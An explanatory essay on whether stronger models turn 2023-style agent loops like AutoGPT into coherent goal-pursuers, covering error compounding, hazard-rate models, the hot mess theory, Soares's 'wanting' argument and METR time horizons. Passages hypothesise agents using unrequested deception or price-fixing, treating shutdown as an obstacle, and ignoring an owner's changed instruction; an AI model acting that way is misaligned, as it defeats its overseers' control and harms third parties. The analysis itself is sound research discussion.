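# Do more capable models turn incoherent AI agents into coherent strategists?

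## What the 2023 agents did and how their failures were explained

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model so it can choose again. Most people first heard of the idea in the spring of 2023. On 30 March, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that let anyone with paid access to OpenAI's models type in a goal and leave the software to work on it. GPT-4, the strongest of those models, had come out earlier that month. *Agents on the Brain*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports that by 21 April AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers star projects that interest them.

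The agents' goals could be very broad. AutoGPT's own example, quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, was an agent that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Such an open-ended mandate has no natural stopping point or fixed method, unlike a bounded task such as fixing a named software bug, which has a clear end and a test of success.

In most of the 2023 runs, the agents achieved little. They repeated the same steps, strayed from the task or ran up bills, and observers disagreed about why. Some thought language models lacked something that any real agent needs. Others blamed parts that engineers could replace, such as a weak model or a short memory. Nearly everything in these systems has changed since, so it is now possible to check who was right.

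The answer bears on an older argument about whether advanced AI has to take the form of an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI could consist of bounded services rather than one agent pursuing goals in the world. A translation system, for example, could draw on deep knowledge of psychology and history and still only translate. Drexler also warned that people might deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", and thought these would raise particularly difficult problems. If better parts are enough to make an AutoGPT-style program work, anyone with access to a strong model can build one.

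### How an agent loop works

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. The model itself retains nothing between calls. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

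This only works up to a point, because every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which had to hold both the prompt and the reply. Once a conversation outgrows the window, some of the text has to be dropped. The simplest design drops the oldest text first, so the chatbot gradually loses the instructions it started with, as the developer Allen Pike explained in *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*.

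An agent loop, or scaffold, is software that repeatedly gives a language model its goal and recent history, runs the action the model chooses and gives it the result. The history soon outgrows the model's context window, so most loops include external memory (notes, files or a database) that the agent writes to and later reads. The agent stack consists of one or more models, the loop, the tools and the memory. When people say that "the agent" failed, the fault may be in any part of the stack.

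One cycle of AutoGPT shows how the pieces fit. The AI researcher Lilian Weng, in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (2023), reproduced the program's standing instructions. Han Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, an article for the software company Jina AI, printed a log entry from an agent called VueGPT, whose job was to build a to-do-list website with the Vue toolkit. Dan Chen, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a second Sequoia essay, described what the code does around the model. Put together, the steps are these:

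1. **Goal.** The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT places them in a fixed prompt that tells the model to decide everything without help from the user. The prompt lists twenty commands, among them searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running Python code, starting another agent and declaring the task complete. It also warns that short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files at once.
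2. **Proposed subtask.** The model replies in a set format, with fields for its reasoning, plan and self-criticism, followed by one command. VueGPT's plan was to look for a new version of Vue, install it if there was one, and then build the website. The self-criticism field contained the word "None".
3. **Tool call.** AutoGPT extracts the command from the reply. The user can approve it, approve a batch of further steps in advance, or type a comment. VueGPT's command was a Google search for the latest Vue version.
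4. **Result.** The loop runs the command and adds the output to the history as more text.
5. **Stored note.** The model can spend a later step writing the finding to a file. AutoGPT also keeps earlier steps in a vector database, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can find entries with a similar meaning.
6. **Next prompt.** AutoGPT assembles the goals, the command list, any retrieved notes and as much recent history as will fit, and calls the model again.

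The model writes the plan, criticizes it and decides when a subtask is finished. Chen describes an extra call that AutoGPT makes to have the proposed action reviewed, but the reviewer is also a language model reading text. Unless the user steps in, the only outside check is the output of the command.

BabyAGI, which the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time, worked through a queue of tasks. Nakajima modeled it on a personal routine of doing the first thing on a list, adding new things during the day and reordering the list at night. The program completed the task at the top, generated new tasks based on the result and sorted the queue again. According to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, the first version had fewer than 150 lines of code, while AutoGPT had grown to about 7,300. As Fortune (2023) reported, this small first version did not execute its responses,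 so "completing" a task meant producing text about it. Other developers soon made versions that acted.

### What went wrong

The best-known fault was repetition. Xiao collected Twitter reports of AutoGPT runs that were still looping after a whole night. Sequoia Capital described agents that got stuck repeating the same task. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, told Fast Company Middle East that the agents could not recognize that they had already done something and were going in a loop.

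Omar had also seen an agent that was supposed to do market research on waterproof shoes begin to concentrate on shoelaces. This is a small case of goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long run. A short context window can explain looping, because the record of finished work might drop out. It explains drift less well, because AutoGPT put the user's goals into every prompt, so an AutoGPT run that drifted still had the goal in its context. The explanation would work better if the large amount of recent text about shoelaces outweighed a line or two about shoes.

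The agents also invented files and steps. When Chen gave an agent the job of planning a daughter's birthday party, its first command was to read "daughter_preferences.txt", a file that did not exist. A person would learn from the error and ask the daughter, but the 2023 agents often stopped making progress. In Chen's other example, an agent tries to open a tweet, receives the web error "403: Unauthorized", and does not realize that logging in might help. Sequoia Capital similarly said that, with so little outside feedback, an agent could get stuck on a step it had made up.

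The agents were best at research, and many runs never got much beyond it. In *On AutoGPT* (April 2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked what the program had accomplished and answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", before conceding that some users found it a faster way to do market research than ordinary chat. Chen compared the agents to new MBA graduates, very good at describing plausible solutions and very poor at carrying them out. An agent with an open-ended goal can easily keep researching, because one more search is always a defensible next step and nothing in the loop indicates when it knows enough.

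Users paid for the loop's whole prompt again at every step. Xiao calculated the cost of a call that fills GPT-4's context window, with 80% of the tokens in the prompt and 20% in the reply. The 6,400 prompt tokens cost $0.192 at $0.03 per thousand, and the 1,600 reply tokens cost $0.096 at $0.06 per thousand, for a total of $0.288 a step. At 50 steps, which Xiao thought typical of a small task, the total is $14.40. AutoGPT couldn't save a successful chain of steps as a reusable procedure, so a user who had paid $14.40 to find a Christmas recipe would pay the same again to find one for Thanksgiving. Xiao also estimated that a GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. At that rate, an eight-hour loop would make 2,880 calls and cost at most about $830, since not every call fills the window.

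These reports are good evidence that the faults were common but poor evidence of what caused them. They come from demonstrations, tweets and short informal tests, mostly within weeks of the release. Nobody published success rates. Many users had no access to GPT-4 and ran the loop on the weaker GPT-3.5, and AutoGPT's code kept changing. To find out which part was at fault, someone would have had to change one part while keeping the others the same.

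### Weak parts or deep limits

Observers who blamed the agents' components did not all blame the same ones. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the finite context window as a reason the programs strayed from their tasks. He was still hopeful about them, and Latent Space quotes him calling AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". Weng began with the context window too, which left too little room for history and detailed instructions, and added that retrieving notes from a database works less well than having the whole text in view. Weng also wrote that models were bad at adjusting a plan after an unexpected error, and that their replies so often broke the required format that much of AutoGPT's code existed to parse them.

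Xiao hardly mentioned the context window. Xiao described the model as writing a program in a very small language whose functions are AutoGPT's commands. On this account, success depends on how much those functions can express and how well the model can divide a problem into them, and both fell short in 2023. Xiao thought the vector database was overkill, because agents rarely ran for more than a few thousand steps and an ordinary search through that many entries takes less than a second. If so, a faster memory store would not have helped. Sequoia Capital stressed that agents learned nothing from earlier attempts. Chen asked for a better browser and a better way to select commands, and above all for better models, perhaps with extra training on records of agents at work.

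Mowshowitz thought tinkering would fix most of these failures. He called looping "easy enough to fix", said no one had yet tried the obvious remedies for distraction, and expected versions built on a future GPT-5 to be much more robust. In the short term, he expected the successful agents to be "less universal, less auto", with narrower goals and a set of tricks already known to work.

Sarah Constantin took the opposing view in an essay that Mowshowitz summarized and answered. She accepted that a powerful goal-driven AI was physically possible and would be dangerous, but denied that AutoGPT or its near successors were on the way to becoming one. She did not expect such a system in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. She thought these agents lacked a causal model, a representation of what would happen if the agent took one action instead of another, which is more than knowing which events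 tend to appear together in text. She thought they also lacked a goal that stays the same when the agent's way of describing the world changes. For example, a shopkeeper who learns that most of the profit comes from repairs still knows what "profit" refers to and reorganizes the shop accordingly. A system that has only learned how talk about profit usually continues may not be able to do the same.

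This is a serious argument, and the 2023 reports fit it well. A system that had learned only how plans sound would be expected to write fluent plans and then act helplessly. Constantin also observed that people spend much of their day on autopilot, following familiar scripts, and only sometimes stop to model the situation afresh. Language models might do a great deal of useful work on autopilot without ever acquiring the ability to model a situation afresh.

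Mowshowitz had three replies. First, he thought that with years of work by many programmers, software around the model could probably hold a goal steady as well as people do. Second, he argued that a good model of the world has to include causes, so causal understanding should develop as models improve. Third, he thought the commercial reward for solving the problem was enormous, whereas Constantin thought the incentive was modest. The second reply is the most important, but in 2023 it was a conjecture.

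The two explanations make different predictions. If the limits are deep, a longer context window gives the model more text to continue, and a better model continues it more skilfully, but neither supplies what is missing. Agents should still loop and drift after every upgrade, though they might start later. Upgrades should help most with routine work, where the right next step resembles something in the training text, and less in new situations.

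If instead the parts were weak, the same kind of loop should start to work once engineers replace them, and each repair should reduce particular faults. A longer window or better notes should reduce repetition, because the agent would still have a record of finished work. A better model should invent fewer files and try logging in after a 403 error. Two measures that observers lacked in 2023 make this easier to test. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between repeated runs rather than from a consistent mistake. Steadily growing time horizons would be evidence against a fixed limit, while error-incoherence that stayed high in better models would be evidence for one, particularly since small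 errors can compound over a long run.

One way to misread this test is to credit "better models" and overlook that the 2023 models may have lacked something. If developers train a model on thousands of attempts at real tasks, as Chen suggested, and it then reasons well about cause and effect, Constantin was right that something was missing in 2023 but wrong about how hard it would be to add. Another mistake is to count success on bounded tasks as success in general. Mowshowitz predicted that agents would first become useful in narrower jobs, and a coding agent that can run a test after each change has the outside check that AutoGPT lacked.

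Karpathy's later remarks show how quickly coding agents improved. In October 2025, according to the technology newsletter Newcomer, he said that agents still failed a couple of steps into a job because they lacked "continual learning", the ability to keep learning from experience. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says coding agents "got really good" in November 2025. By March 2026, Karpathy was saying that the normal way of building software had completely changed (Fortune, 2026). His remarks are strong testimony about programming, but weak evidence about an agent that has a business to run and no test to pass.

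### What "coherent" can mean

"Coherent" covers several abilities, and an agent may have some without others. For example, an agent might be told to run a shop and make as much money as possible.

Persistence, the lowest level, means that the agent keeps working on its goal without looping, forgetting the goal or stopping. For example, after three months the shop agent still reorders milk when the shelf runs low. It also keeps track of its deliveries, so it doesn't order the same one twice.

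Adaptation means the agent notices when a plan is failing and changes it to suit the facts. For example, an agent running a shop stocks umbrellas for a wet spring, but the spring is dry. After two weeks without a sale, the agent marks the umbrellas down and gives the space to cold drinks.

Strategy means accepting early losses for later gains and planning around what other parties will do. An agent running a coffee shop, for example, might sell coffee at a loss for the first month to win regular customers, after considering whether the café across the road would cut its prices in response and how long the shop's cash would last if it did.

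Unrequested means are steps, such as deception or price-fixing, that nobody asked for but that an agent takes because they serve the goal. For example, the shop agent might write to the café and propose that both keep coffee at four dollars. Unrequested means are a separate question rather than a fourth level, because an agent can use them with very little strategy and a capable strategist may never use them.

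All of these depend on consequentialist behavior, which means choosing actions for their predicted effects on a goal and changing them when the prediction changes. The term refers only to conduct, not to inner experience. One discount on coffee does not establish such behavior, because shops often hold opening sales and a model could be copying the custom. Dropping the discount after learning that the new customers are tourists who will not come back would be much better evidence.

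The failures of 2023 were almost entirely at the two lower levels, persistence and adaptation. The overnight loops and the shoelace incident were failures of persistence, and the agent that could not get past a 403 error failed to adapt. Hardly any run lasted long enough to test strategy. The two explanations may therefore each be right about a different level. Longer context and better notes could cure the looping but leave an agent that keeps working through a bad plan. An agent that revises its plans when they fail might still be unable to plan three months ahead.

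## Theoretical arguments about long runs, errors and goals

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought language models would fail at long outputs. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they choose each token based on the tokens before it, including those they have just produced. He argued that if each token has a small chance of going wrong, the chance that the whole output is right shrinks toward zero as the output grows. In May 2023, about two months after AutoGPT appeared, LeCun told an audience that this could not be fixed with the current architecture, according to notes published as *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023). He repeated the argument in a slide (LeCun, 2024), allowing that "a major redesign" might help. He was still calling the models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

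LeCun's argument was about tokens, but it also applies to an agent loop, where each step is an action. If he was right, better notes and a longer context window would not have prevented AutoGPT's failures.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, like coin tosses, the probabilities multiply:

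P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

LeCun's slide has the same formula as (1 − e)ⁿ, where *e* is the chance of an error at one step. To find the run length at which the agent has an even chance of success, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

With p = 0.9, this is −0.693 divided by −0.105, or about 7 steps. With p = 0.99 it is about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 about 693. Xiao thought 50 steps was typical of a small AutoGPT task. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right would finish such a task about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets 99% right would finish about 60% of the time. The first agent would look competent at any given moment but rarely finish a task of this length, which matches the 2023 reports quite well.

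The same formula undercuts the claim that the problem can't be fixed. When errors are rare, the run length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so each halving of the error rate doubles the run. The run length has no ceiling unless something stops the error rate from falling. LeCun had other reasons for pessimism, including that these models do not really plan and have no common sense, but those claims do not follow from the multiplication.

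The formula also assumes that errors are independent and unrecoverable, which may not hold for real agents. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether those assumptions hold for trained systems that have something to check their work.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Assuming independence can make the formula underestimate success on long tasks. For example, suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives it a 50% chance of success at 69 steps and about a 0.1% chance at 690. It would actually succeed 62% of the time at 69 steps and 50% at 690, because it never fails the easy half.

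The error rate may also change during a run, so the formula could overestimate the agent's chance of success. An agent loop puts the agent's earlier output back into the prompt, so one mistake can lead to others. For example, the birthday-party agent invented a file, which then became part of the history it worked from.

Not every error is fatal, either. If 1% of tokens contained a fatal error, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time, and chatbots were already doing far better than that in 2023. Most tokens can vary without harm. Many business decisions can too. A shop that orders too much milk, for example, loses a few dollars but stays in business. The formula fits tasks in which every step must be correct, such as a proof or a software installation, better than it fits running a shop.

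The most important assumption is that the agent cannot repair its errors. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the run length at which the agent has an even chance of avoiding one grows from 69 steps to 693. If the agent repairs 99% of its errors, that length is about 6,900 steps. Even if each repair took ten extra steps, repairs would add only about 10% to the length of the run.

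So a modest improvement in checking can matter as much as a very large improvement in the model. But the checks have to catch errors that the model misses. AutoGPT's reviewer was also a language model, so it could easily miss the same errors as the model it was checking, whereas the result of a software test doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Checks also help little if they find an error only after it can't be undone, such as a bad lease that the agent has already signed.

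### Ord's half-life model

In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and compared each agent's success rate with the time people needed for the same tasks. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of the results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that for every minute of work a human would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got.

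This is the compounding-error formula with human minutes in place of steps. Success declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon *T* is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task that takes a human *t* minutes is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

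The model also gives the time horizon for any other success rate *q*, which is T × ln(q)/ln(0.5). If an agent's horizon is one hour at 50%, it would be about 19 minutes at 80%, 9 minutes at 90% and 52 seconds at 99%. METR had found that 50% horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model would be refuted if the 80% horizon were not about a third of the 50% horizon, or if doubling a task's length did not square the success rate. The most direct refutation would be finding that an agent halfway through a task was more or less likely to fail in the next minute than one that had just started.

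There were early signs that the half-life model did not fit the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, while the half-life model predicts 0.32. Ord thought the gap was within the margin of error. But the METR paper reports that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons across AI models, and the half-life model predicts a factor of three.

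Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. (A *k* of 0.7 would produce METR's factor of five.) Every model had a *k* below 1, and the strongest ones clustered between 0.6 and 0.9. Humans had a *k* of about 0.37. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but *k* had no clear connection with model size. Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord, who wrote in February 2026 that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*).

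The data probably don't justify that conclusion, though it would be good news for long runs. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For the agent that never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the rest, success across all tasks drops quickly at first and then levels off. The agent seems to become safer with time, although the risk within each task never changes. Zhao (2026) proved more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that a pooled Weibull curve with k below 1 can come from tasks whose hazard is falling, constant or rising.

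Running the same task more than once helps to separate these cases. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the single long run should succeed more often than the two short runs both do. In METR's data, it did not. For a typical strong model, the rate at which two runs both succeeded matched the single-run rate on tasks only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, while a constant hazard predicts twice as long.

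Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the hazard rises. But Zhao's method relies on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, such as an equal spread of difficulty among short and long tasks. In METR's newer data, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even if the hazard does rise, errors may be compounding, or a task's difficulty for an AI may just grow faster than the time a person needs for it. The half-life is therefore still a useful rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, but nobody has yet established whether an agent's risk of failing rises or falls as it works. Estimates of the horizon at high reliability are especially uncertain. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's own curve gives, and the data don't favor either curve.

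### Whether smarter systems are less coherent

An agent could make very few errors on each task and still have no stable goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, discussed this possibility in an essay published three weeks before AutoGPT came out (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on the assumption that a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal more consistently than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people are very intelligent yet often sabotage themselves, and because a clear rival goal was almost never the cause when language models misbehaved. Small changes in the wording of the prompt, or in the random numbers used to pick tokens, could change what the models did. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which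 he called the hot mess theory.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, who all had or were pursuing a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five raters then sorted the entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The coherence raters had to consider how well an entity's behavior could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He did not tell the raters the hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each rater.

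Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. Raters also judged the models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed many of its weaknesses. The sample was tiny and the raters had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests they interpreted the question differently. Behavior may also look incoherent only because the observer can't follow the plan. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

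A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* adds that the survey question combines at least two ideas of coherence. The commenter would agree that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is also far more capable. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about agents from the survey. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an entity's effective power is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the entity is five times as effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that a system's influence on its environment matters more than its coherence.

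The survey also compares different kinds of things at one moment, rather than following one kind as it improves. An anemone ranks as coherent partly because it does so little, so its ranking has almost nothing to do with the ability to persist, adapt or strategize.

The essay's most useful contribution may be a footnote that restates the theory in statistical terms. A system can fail to do what people want because of bias, which is consistent error in one direction, or variance, which is unpredictability from one run to the next. The theory predicts that variance will dominate as systems become smarter. Bias and variance can be measured without asking anyone's opinion, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) later measured both for language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

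### Whether long tasks require "wanting"

In November 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued for nearly the opposite view in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. People had been saying that language models turned out not to want things very much, so those who had expected goal-driven AI should change their minds. Soares replied that the models also couldn't do long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact. The argument runs as follows:

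1. Long tasks in the real world meet obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. To reach a distant target anyway, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and turn back toward the same target. A system that wanders off after every surprise will usually miss.
3. A system that keeps turning back toward an outcome, from many starting points and past many obstacles, "wants" that outcome in the behaviorist sense. This is a description of conduct and implies nothing about feelings. A blender that crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in would qualify.
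4. Systems that become better at long tasks will therefore show more of this wanting.

Soares also claimed, with less argument, that the target doesn't have to be the one the developers trained for or the user asked for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans wanted things like good food and sex, which used to lead to descendants. Birth control then let them have sex without having children. If an AI's targets differ from its instructions in a similar way, an attempt to shut it down could become another obstacle for it to get around.

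The third premise is a definition, so the argument depends mostly on the second, which in effect says that long tasks require adaptation in pursuit of a fixed goal. That is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But better models tend to be better at most things, and fixing software is a bounded task, so this is only weak support for a claim about open-ended goals.

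Some tasks also look long without needing much of this ability. Soares had given the example of a book series with a lot of foreshadowing. In the Alignment Forum comments on his post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one critic answered that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then put the hints in. An AI could do the same with ordinary external memory.

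The critic's main objection was that being good at answering "Which action would maximize X?" is different from wanting X, since the same system may give equally good advice about Y. A defender of Soares responded by quoting an earlier comment in which Soares argued that the world is too complicated for anyone to write the whole plan in advance. The plan would need a branch for every possible surprise, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Another critic then asked why one couldn't just ask the system again at each step.

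That is what an agent loop such as AutoGPT does. If such a system worked well, the whole agent stack would steer toward the goal, and so would "want" it in the behaviorist sense. But the goal would be a few lines of text that the user could change. The critics saw no reason why this kind of wanting would make an agent resist its user, and accused Soares of switching from a harmless meaning of "want" to a dangerous one. Defenders replied that wanting comes in degrees, that an AutoGPT-style loop already gives a model somewhat more of it, and that whether people can see and control what an AI wants is a separate question.

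How developers train the model matters a great deal. One critic imagined an agent working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work. This training might produce an agent that tries to take steps a reviewer would approve and has no goal of its own for month six. The same critic conceded that this reassuring view might be wrong if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, rather than from imitating people or following a human-designed loop.

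Steven Byrnes, in a later review below Soares's post, thought the central point was correct but obvious. The same observation, that these models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, reassures someone worried about safety and disappoints someone who wants an AI to run a company. Byrnes denied that Soares's point shows disaster is likely. An agent can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and it can put integrity first when the two conflict.

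Some writers make a more formal argument that capable agents will pursue goals. They claim that "coherence theorems" show that an agent will sometimes choose options that are worse by its own standards unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, which is the average score of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They conclude that a very capable agent would have to be a utility maximizer, because it would avoid such choices. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem shows this. The best-known one, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be represented as a utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not prove that agents that violate the axioms will choose options that are worse by their own standards.

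Thornley focused on the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Someone who was exactly indifferent would then prefer the egg and the dollar. The usual worry is that a person without a preference could trade the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. But they can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. One could object that following this rule is much the same as filling in the missing preferences. But the agent's choices would still depend on what it had turned down before, which they would not do if it followed a fixed ranking of outcomes.

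It is also too easy to find a utility function that fits an agent's behavior. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if the scores apply to whole histories of actions. For example, an AutoGPT agent that repeats a search all night maximizes a function that scores that history highest. Consistent choices alone are therefore poor evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal in the world. None of this refutes Soares, whose argument depends on obstacles and not on theorems.

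### What experiments could check

Most of these arguments lead to testable predictions about agents. Thornley's is a partial exception, because it concerns what a capable agent could be like rather than what it will be like.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: errors compound | Success falls as pⁿ when researchers add steps of equal difficulty, and a planted error usually ruins the run. | Agents repair most planted errors, or error rates keep falling with each new model. |
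| Ord: constant hazard | In the same task cut off at several lengths, the chance of failing in the next minute stays the same. | The chance of failing rises or falls as the agent gets further. |
| Sohl-Dickstein: hot mess | Error-incoherence rises as models become more capable. | The remaining errors of better models become more consistent from run to run. |
| Soares: long tasks need wanting | Agents that finish longer tasks also return to their goal more reliably after an unfamiliar obstacle. | Agents finish long, unpredictable tasks but give up or change direction when an experimenter adds a new obstacle. |
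| Thornley: preferences can have gaps | A capable agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid trades that make it worse off. | Agents with such gaps keep losing money through them, even when they know which trades are coming. |

Soares and the critics both expect a capable agent to get around obstacles, so a further test is needed to settle their dispute over where its goal comes from. Suppose a shop agent has spent six weeks maximizing profit, and the owner then tells it to give the remaining stock to charity. If the critics are right, we would expect the agent to drop its pricing plans and start looking for charities. If Soares's second claim is right, we would expect some agents to keep protecting the shop's profits, perhaps by giving away only what they could not have sold.

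## How long a task agents can now finish

Under the compounding-error formula, an agent's runs can keep getting longer if its error rate keeps falling. METR's time horizons are the best record of whether that has happened. GPT-4, released in the same month as AutoGPT, had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes. By November 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a week. The growth remains after any reasonable correction to the method, but nearly all of it was measured on bounded tasks that a computer can score.

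### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained and has an automatic test of success. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has completed a task, METR usually estimates its length.
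2. METR puts the model in an agent loop and runs it on every task about six times. Each run passes or fails, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. For a task that takes a person time *t*, it is

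P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, were close to these figures. The same curve gives the agent a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, while Ord's half-life model gives 25%.

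A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours may take an agent far less. An agent can also run for weeks without doing a task METR would call long. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

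At an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies widely from task to task. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

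### From minutes to a working week

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that January update, and the last two from later measurements with the same suite.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
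| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled between seven and eight times in just under three years. Using the larger suite, METR estimated that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Its earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months.

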